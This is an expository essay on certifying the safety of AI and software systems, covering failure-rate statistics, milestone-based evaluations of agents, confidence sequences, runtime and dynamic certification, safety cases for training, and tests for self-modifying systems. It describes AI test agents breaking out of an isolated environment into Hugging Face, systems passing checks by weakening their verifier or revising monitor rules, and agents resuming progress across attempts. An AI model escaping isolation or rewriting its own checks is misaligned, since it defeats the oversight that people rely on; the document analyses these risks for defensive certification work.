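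A good record with earlier projects provides some evidence, though not enough. If a development method has succeeded on all of n similar projects, an observer who started with no opinion about the method would give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next one. After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even that figure optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

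Another idea is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the mission limit after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so progress slows even if every repair works.

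Engineers can also have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, independently of each other, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But it is hard to show that the versions fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence predicted. Joint failures of more reliable programs may be too rare for testing to reveal. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will show no joint failure about 92% of the time.

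Such reliable systems may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept their downtime to three minutes a year until a large outage in 1990. But the evidence for this reliability came from operating many copies of the switches, after the decision to use them.

### The sample size behind a certificate

The statistical certificate in *Bounding the Black Box* would apply this kind of requirement to neural networks. A regulator sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of conditions. The developer then samples the network's behaviour, and the network passes if an upper bound on its failure rate is at most δ. For δ = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the paper recommends using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance but gives no figure.

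For n independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. If the tester counts failures and finds none, the observed average is 0. To rule out a failure rate above δ with confidence 1 − α, the tester sets t = δ and needs n = ln(1/α)/(2δ²) results. Here are the sample sizes at 99% confidence.

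| Failure rate to certify | Exact failure-free test | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 23,026 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million tests per second, the exact test for one in a billion would take 77 minutes, while the test based on Hoeffding's inequality would take about 73,000 years. The inequality has to hold for every possible average, including 50%, where the observed share fluctuates most. The exact test needs far fewer tests because it uses the fact that the share hardly fluctuates near zero. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and might make developers give up on safe models. For a count of failures at δ = 10⁻⁹, the bounds would rule out every model.

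The framework relies on a statistical tool rather than a count of individual failures. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested the tool on an image classifier in *gRoMA*. For each image, the tool makes slightly altered copies and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong label for each one. It fits a normal distribution to these values and uses it to calculate the chance that an alteration misleads the network. Then it averages the results over all images in a category and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average.

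With 100 images per category, average robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Within that margin, the network's failure rate for ships could be as high as 5.5%, about 55 million times the aviation limit.

Hoeffding's inequality gets tighter as the range of scores narrows, so scores that vary little need a smaller sample. Levy and colleagues use a normal distribution to justify assuming that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, but the inequality requires that no score ever fall outside the range. If every alteration of one image in a thousand misleads the network, the true average falls by 0.1 percentage points, but a sample of 100 images would contain no such image 90% of the time. Calculating a probability of 10⁻⁹ from a fitted normal distribution also requires assuming that its shape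 holds out to six standard deviations, far beyond what a few thousand samples can confirm.

The score also differs from the network's overall failure rate because the tool skips images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. This network misclassified 6.3% of its test images. A pedestrian detector scored this way could miss people in clear pictures without lowering its score.

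*Bounding the Black Box* illustrates its framework with an automatic braking system and sets the failure limit at 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the score applies to single images. If the camera takes ten pictures per second, then by the union bound, a failure probability of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image is enough to meet the hourly limit. The paper presents the example as a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rate for it.

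### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities might test whether an AI agent can acquire money or set up its own servers without help, and they hope it fails. Complete successes are rare, so Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided such tasks into milestones and started the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. On one task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone.

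In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what such a record shows about an agent that keeps trying. They want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a given number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The record supports this limit for 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

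The record provides the same evidence in both cases. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, the probability of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is at least 2.5% when p is at most 8.8%, so the evaluator can't rule out a success rate that high. The four probabilities may differ, but the largest product consistent with the record is about 0.006%, which occurs when they are equal.

Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start. To finish, it needs k successes in a row, where k is the number of milestones. Such a streak can begin at any of B − k + 1 attempts and succeeds with probability pᵏ, so by the union bound

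Pr(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) · pᵏ ≈ B · pᵏ.

With k = 4 and p = 8.8%, the union bound stays below 1% up to B = 169 attempts. This bound is slightly too cautious, because a streak that completes the task can begin only at the start or right after a failure. An exact calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any k successes among its B attempts, with as many failures in between as it likes. There are B(B − 1)…(B − k + 1)/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed. When B is much larger than k, this is close to Bᵏ/k!, so

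Pr(completion) ≈ (Bp)ᵏ / k!.

The approximation is accurate when B is large and Bp is small. It is too inaccurate to use at B = 10 and p = 8.8%, where it gives 2.5% but the exact probability of at least four successes is 0.82%. For 11 attempts, the exact probability is 1.2%.

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if failures reset progress, but multiplies it by about 16 if they don't. An agent that passes each milestone with probability 8.8% and keeps its progress would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. If the agent saves progress only after the second milestone, the risk is between those of the other two cases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a bound for such checkpoints, under which the same record supports 20 attempts.

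The rule also determines how much testing an evaluator needs. Limiting the risk to 0.01% over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed test attempts if each failure resets the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Evaluators therefore have to find out how much progress the agent loses when it fails, which is very little if it saves its work to a disk that nobody erases.

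All these results assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone in deployment is no higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption*, and their method doesn't test it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the state it reaches by itself is easier to continue from than the one the evaluators prepared. The paper cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. The model also excludes routes to the goal that bypass a milestone.

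A limit on the average success rate isn't enough. Suppose a hidden condition, such as a weak password on the target system, is present in 8.8% of deployments, and every attempt succeeds if it is present and fails otherwise. If each test attempt uses a newly drawn deployment, the agent passes each milestone 8.8% of the time. But in a run that stays in one deployment, it completes all four milestones in its first four attempts with probability 8.8%, not the 0.006% that independent attempts would give, because if the first attempt succeeds, the others will too.

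### Checking the results after every run

So far, the tester has fixed the number of runs in advance, but in practice people look at the results as they arrive and stop when they like them. Suppose a tester restarts the count after each collision and waits for 299 clean shifts in a row. A robot with a 2% risk of collision per shift has a 0.24% chance of passing on any one attempt, but with unlimited restarts it will eventually pass, after about 21,000 shifts on average.

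Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. A 95% interval contains the true value with probability 95% at one sample size chosen beforehand. If the tester recalculates it after every run, each new interval is another opportunity for error. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe a remedy that dates back at least to 1967. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with

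Pr(every interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence differs from ordinary intervals by putting "for all t" inside the probability statement. With probability 95%, its intervals are correct at every t, whereas ordinary intervals guarantee only that, for each t, the interval at that time is correct with probability 95%. A tester using a confidence sequence can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, or carry on after a disappointing result.

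The simplest confidence sequences come from a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. To test whether a robot's risk is below 1%, the tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 after each clean shift and by 0.1 after each collision. If the risk is 1% or more, the score doesn't rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the score after every shift and pass the robot as soon as it reaches 20.

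Passing this test takes 332 shifts without a collision, 33 more than the fixed test. A collision adds about 255 shifts rather than ending the test, so a robot that has one early on can pass after 587. If one runs a test of this kind against every possible value of the risk at once, the values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence.

These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For results between 0 and 1, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas, suitably rescaled, gives a margin after t observations of

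0.85 · √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / t).

At 95% confidence and t = 10,000, the formula gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for an interval from Hoeffding's inequality at a single sample size. Like that inequality, it gives loose bounds when failures are rare. After 10,000 runs without a failure, it still allows a risk of up to 2.1%, whereas the failure-free test gives an upper bound of 0.03%. Howard and colleagues also construct sequences that adapt to how much the results vary, and these are better suited to small risks.

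A confidence sequence stays valid even if the risk changes during testing, but it then describes the average risk so far. Suppose a robot had no risk for 9,000 shifts, and a new floor plan raised it to 5% for the next 1,000. The average over all 10,000 shifts is 0.5%, a tenth of the risk on the next shift. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows more generally that evidence gathered before certification does not limit later conduct unless observation or control continues.

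## When the certified system changes

A proof or a test record applies only to the version that somebody analysed or tested. Certifying each new version from scratch takes a lot of work, and it is impossible if the system changes during a run.

### Certification that continues in operation

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed leaving part of the certification until the system is running. Traditional certification examines software in its final form, but many systems get their final configuration only at installation or startup, and adaptive systems change their own functions in use.

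Rushby starts from the assurance case, which sets out the safety claims, the evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Ideally the argument is a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

The system S provably meets the requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true. Any doubts appear in the list of assumptions instead of as a word like "probably" in the conclusion. Monitors can check some of the assumptions while the system runs.

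For example, the 0.98% risk for the warehouse robot assumes that somebody comes near with probability 0.01 per decision. A monitor could raise an alarm at the 15th encounter of a shift. Few shifts in the original warehouse have that many encounters, but most shifts in the busy one do. An alarm doesn't mean a collision is coming, so the right response might be to log it, or to slow the robot down until engineers have recalculated the risk.

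Monitors can't check every assumption. In 2005, a unit that supplies flight data on a Boeing 777 restarted near Perth while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart procedure assumed at most one fault, and the autopilot responded to practically random data. Detecting which component is faulty isn't always possible, so no monitor could have checked this assumption directly. For such cases, Rushby suggests a monitor that compares the software's behaviour with its behaviour during testing and reports anything unusual, though it may also report harmless situations that nobody tested.

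The choice of requirements to monitor also matters. Certified aircraft software rarely violates its detailed requirements, but those requirements can be wrong. In another incident in 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers between tanks gave the right commands but couldn't transmit them, and the backup didn't take over because the second computer hadn't failed completely. A monitor could have caught the problem by checking a rule such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", but not by checking the computers against their own requirements.

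An automatic response can be worse than the fault. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to regain control of the aircraft when their displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, and the display system had reset itself because its designers had considered such a rate implausible.

Rushby doesn't want monitoring to replace pre-deployment analysis. The theorem and the monitors together support the requirement only while all the assumptions hold, including those that no monitor checks. They don't provide a run-level bound, because they give no probability that an assumption will fail. The "dynamic safety cases" mentioned at the start use monitors in a similar way.

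### Revising the permitted uses

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* treats a certificate as a list of permitted pairs, each a use and a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. Three stages of testing can add pairs, remove them or lead to a redesign. Early tests take place in a laboratory or on a model. Transitional tests put the system into difficult real situations, under close control, to find out where it fails. In confirmatory tests, the system operates within its permitted pairs while people watch for failures. Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever they learn something new. The paper compares this process to drug approval, where a drug is first available for narrow uses under careful oversight.

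Its example is a delivery drone that has to land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, but must not land on a ground delivery robot. The designer at first assumes that the probabilities of losing and regaining the connection are equal, and a model checker calculates that the drone can complete its delivery without an incident at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designer recalculates with the model.

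The outcome might be a condition such as p₁ ≤ 0.15. A city may fail this condition even if a suburb meets it, because buildings weaken the signal. The designer could then fit a better radio, add signal towers, or leave the city off the list. The designer could also let the drone land only on roofs, where there are no ground robots. That is safe whatever p₁ and p₂ are, but the drone may have to wait on a roof for a long time.

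The 93% run-level bound comes from the model, not from the revision process. That process determines when engineers calculate a new bound and where that bound applies. It doesn't limit the chance that at least one revision is a mistake. This chance grows with every revision, just as the chance that a fallible check passes a bad proposal grows when a controller keeps submitting proposals.

### Changes that the law allows in advance

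The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess each system's compliance before putting it on the market, and to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment don't count. The Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages.

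The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application.

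Both arrangements extend approval from a single version to a family of versions, together with a procedure for moving between them. This is the legal counterpart of treating a robot's weights as part of its state and its learning rule as part of its configuration. However, many small changes, each acceptable by itself, can add up. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Jean Feng and colleagues, who studied this problem in updates to medical software under the name "bio-creep". If each version may be up to one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates can lower accuracy from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original instead of its predecessor would prevent this.

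### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument for deploying a system in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing an AI system, including training it, as well as deploying it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, since each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards,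 operating practices and the investigation of incidents. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

The argument here is about a training process, and the weights change throughout it, so a certificate for any one set of weights would be out of date almost immediately. Evidence about the training environment can stay valid longer. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

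The argument is similar to the one for a gate whose guarantee doesn't depend on the controller behind it. It has the same weakness, because a more capable model may find a way around the barriers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now says isolation alone isn't enough, and it also monitors its frontier models in most settings.

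### Proofs about one's own successor

Some systems propose their own changes. The *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful. As Wu and colleagues explain, the proof must show that making the change now is better than continuing as before, which includes searching for other proofs. The machine can handle uncertainty if its model contains probabilities. In practice, nobody knows how to get a suitable model, or such proofs, for changes to a complex learning system.

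Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve successors by the same standard that the successors will apply to theirs, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The aim is an agent that could modify itself a billion times without accumulating risk. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, surviving a billion of them would be practically impossible. But if every proof relies on the same axioms, the main risk is that an axiom is false, and this risk is the same after one modification as after a billion. The failures then coincide, as they do in the earlier example of the shift with the upside-down scanner.

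The standard itself causes a logical problem. Suppose an agent approves a successor only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the successor will act safely. The successor takes an action after proving in T that the action is safe. The agent can't examine every future action, so it has to prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. T could therefore prove this for every φ only if it proved every statement, including false ones. An agent using a stronger system can approve a successor using a weaker one, but then each generation must use a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer partial ways around this obstacle.

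A designer could also stop risk from accumulating without proof, by making the allowed error of each modification shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. Or the designer could find a danger score that, on average, never rises from one version to the next. Ville's inequality would then limit the risk over any number of modifications, but it is unclear what such a score would measure for a self-modifying agent. Both methods need probabilities, and estimates from one version's tests may be wrong once the next version meets new situations.

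### A statistical test for every modification

Wu and colleagues choose shrinking errors. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test of whether a candidate has a higher average score than the current version on a fixed distribution of test cases. Each score is between 0 and 1.

1. Propose candidates and, if desired, compare them roughly on development data.
2. Select one candidate and freeze it, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
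3. Assign the test an error limit αₖ, where k counts all confirmation tests so far, including failed ones.
4. Compare the two versions on fresh test cases. Adopt the candidate only if it passes.
5. Record the result and continue from whichever version is now in use.

On attempt k, the probability that the test accepts a candidate no better than the current system must be at most αₖ, whatever happened in earlier attempts. If these limits add up to at most δ, then by the union bound the probability that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. If the scoring stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average score never falls, however many changes the system makes.

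One valid schedule is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), the same as the earlier one for an unlimited horizon. With δ = 5%, the first test has a limit of 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%.

One suitable test, similar to Wald's, keeps a running total that starts at 1, rises by 25% whenever the candidate is right and the current version is wrong, and falls by 25% in the opposite case. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ, by Ville's inequality. Passing the first test requires a total of 40, which takes 17 wins if there are no losses. The tenth requires 2,200, which takes 35 wins.

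The scoring program, access to test data, the test code and the record of the error budget form a protected layer that no candidate can bypass or rewrite. Otherwise a candidate could pass by making the test easier. Wu and colleagues say that any change to this layer needs a separate argument, so the method doesn't allow a system to rewrite its own verifier.

### What the tests cost

In the main experiment, the system adjusted a numerical integration method. It could divide the range of integration into 8 to 64 intervals, and its score was the share of 36 problems that it solved to within a set tolerance. Each policy had 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. The screening step compared the two versions on only eight randomly drawn problems. The results for a tolerance of 0.001 were as follows:

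| Policy | Runs with a non-improving change | Final share solved | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test with a 5% limit each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test with shrinking limits | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone is unreliable. In every run where it adopted a non-improving change, at least one adopted change made the system worse. But the shrinking limits did no better than an ordinary 5% limit for each test, and they needed slightly more comparisons. With a tolerance of 0.0001, no policy adopted a non-improving change, and all except "reject every change" solved 61.0% of the problems. Screening alone needed 320 comparisons per run to do this, while the shrinking limits needed 1,021.

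The case for shrinking limits is therefore mainly theoretical. With a constant limit, a useless change will eventually pass if enough are proposed, but the experiment had too few borderline candidates for this to happen.

In simulations with artificial data, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with shrinking limits adopted a non-improving change, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% of runs with a constant 5% limit. But the shrinking limits led to lower scores and more testing in all four settings. At least 98.7% of the reduction in errors came from runs whose only mistakes were adopting changes that had no effect. The theorem counts these as errors, although they do no harm.

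Later improvements also become harder to adopt. In these simulations, a small real improvement passed about 29% of the time with a 5% limit, but less than 5% of the time with the limit for the tenth test. Even the best possible test with the same 512 samples would have passed it less than 15% of the time at that limit. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from a single attempt can never exceed some fixed strength, only finitely many changes will ever pass, so the system needs ever stronger evidence to keep improving.

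They also tried the method on an image classifier with 100 categories. The first candidate raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the system kept the first. Each test took about half a minute, while training took roughly four hours in total. The procedure worked in practice, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

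A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean a safer system. If the score is the share of parcels delivered, a warehouse robot could improve it by driving faster, and its collision risk could rise from 0.98% to 3% per shift. The designer could instead score each shift 1 if it contains no collision and 0 otherwise. If the first version's risk is at most 1% and conditions in the warehouse stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ this run-level bound also holds for every later version, however many changes are made.

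Such evidence takes many shifts to gather. Suppose a candidate has a risk of 0.5% and the version it would replace has a risk of 0.98%. For a 90% chance of adopting the candidate on the first attempt, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about a million shifts from each version. The exact test that Wu and colleagues used for images would need about 7,000.

### Revising the requirement

Requirements can change too. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, considers cases where an AI system proposes changes to a monitor's rules. In a hospital, a rule might require a documented response to a low-oxygen alert within a certain time in at least 90% of cases. If the hospital changes its staffing or sensors, the rule may no longer fit. But a learning system free to revise the rule without restriction could also remove all violations by weakening it.

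Lanotte's remedy divides the rule into fixed and adjustable parts. The rule applies whenever a protected trigger *or* an adjustable one occurs, and a response counts only if it meets a protected condition *and* an adjustable one. The designer also fixes the permitted range for the deadline and the required success rate. After any number of revisions, the rule still covers every protected trigger, and every successful response still meets the protected condition. This is an invariant, like the one for the braking robot, except that each step is a revision of the rule.

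The invariant isn't enough. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are critical. If staff respond in time to 98% of the ordinary alerts but only 40% of the critical ones, the overall success rate is 95.1%, and a revised rule that requires 92% would pass. Lanotte therefore requires separate evidence for the protected triggers. Since only one alert in 20 is critical, collecting a given amount of this evidence takes about 20 times as many alerts. In Lanotte's simulations, the problem arose with a proposer trained only to maximise the overall rate, not to deceive.

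In a second result, an alert that is still open when the rule changes stays under the rule that was in force when the alert began. Without this convention, the same events could count as a success or a failure depending on when the rule changed, and a system could escape an imminent violation by changing the rule.

Lanotte also limits the total probability of ever activating an unsupported revision. But this limit concerns the alerts collected as evidence before the activation, and applying it to later alerts requires also assuming that conditions remain stable. The designer also has to choose the protected parts well. Without a protected trigger, there is no separate check, and a protected condition that is too demanding may rule out every useful revision.

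### Gumbau's impossibility argument

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can determine whether a safety property will still hold after a system's next modification. On this view, a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system is no longer general.

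The argument represents a modification as a computable rule Φ that turns any program x into its successor Φ(x). The safety property P depends only on what a program computes. Φ must remove P from at least one program and must not give P to a program that never produces output. The theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) agree on P, meaning that both have it or neither does. Because this agreement depends only on what x computes, the proof can apply Rice's theorem to it.

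The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the theorem is about programs whose safety is unknown and the conclusion is about a system already known to be safe. In the paper's own example, P means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the successor keeps only the answer for input 0. No successor has P, so if the present program is known to have P, it is easy to decide whether the next one will. The undecidable part is whether the present program has P.

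The conclusion does hold for a different rule. Under this rule, the successor reads its predecessor's answer for input 0 as the code of another program. For input y, it runs that program for y steps, then answers if the program is still running and loops forever if it has stopped. The successor therefore answers every input exactly when the other program never stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether the successor answers every input would solve the halting problem, even if the predecessor is known to answer every input. So the paper's claim of undecidability holds for some rules of change, but not for all the rules that the theorem covers.

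As with Rice's theorem, this limit applies only to methods that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular successor. The rule Φ is computable, so the certifier can compute the successor before it runs and analyse it like any other fixed program. If the analysis finds no proof, the certifier can refuse the change and keep the present version. Whether the system never changes or changes thousands of times, it stays safe as long as the proofs are right and their assumptions hold.

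Restricted changes can be easier still. The braking robot could get a new neural network every night, and the proof for its decision module and backup controller would still hold. The theorem doesn't apply, because replacing only the network never breaks the safety property. The decision module only compares a speed with a distance, however sophisticated the network is, so it doesn't fit Gumbau Mezquita's other argument, that a supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would therefore need a supervisor of its own.

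Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but points out that the search can take far too long to carry out. He adds that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds on *all* possible finite hardware. The length of the search is a serious practical limit. The undecidability result matters less, because a certifier only has to deal with the hardware that the next version will use.

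The paper also claims that any limited method of checking that doesn't reject correct evidence can approve every version in some sequence while the property keeps failing. The existence of such a sequence isn't decisive for statistical tests. A bad robot can also complete 299 shifts without a collision, and the test is designed to make this improbable. The objection is stronger if the system can predict which test cases will come up, because the error limits then no longer hold.

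A cautious certifier will still refuse some changes that would have been harmless. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a loss of generality, though the size of the loss depends on the restriction. The braking robot can use any network behind its decision module, while a system that needs a full proof for every change may be able to change very little.
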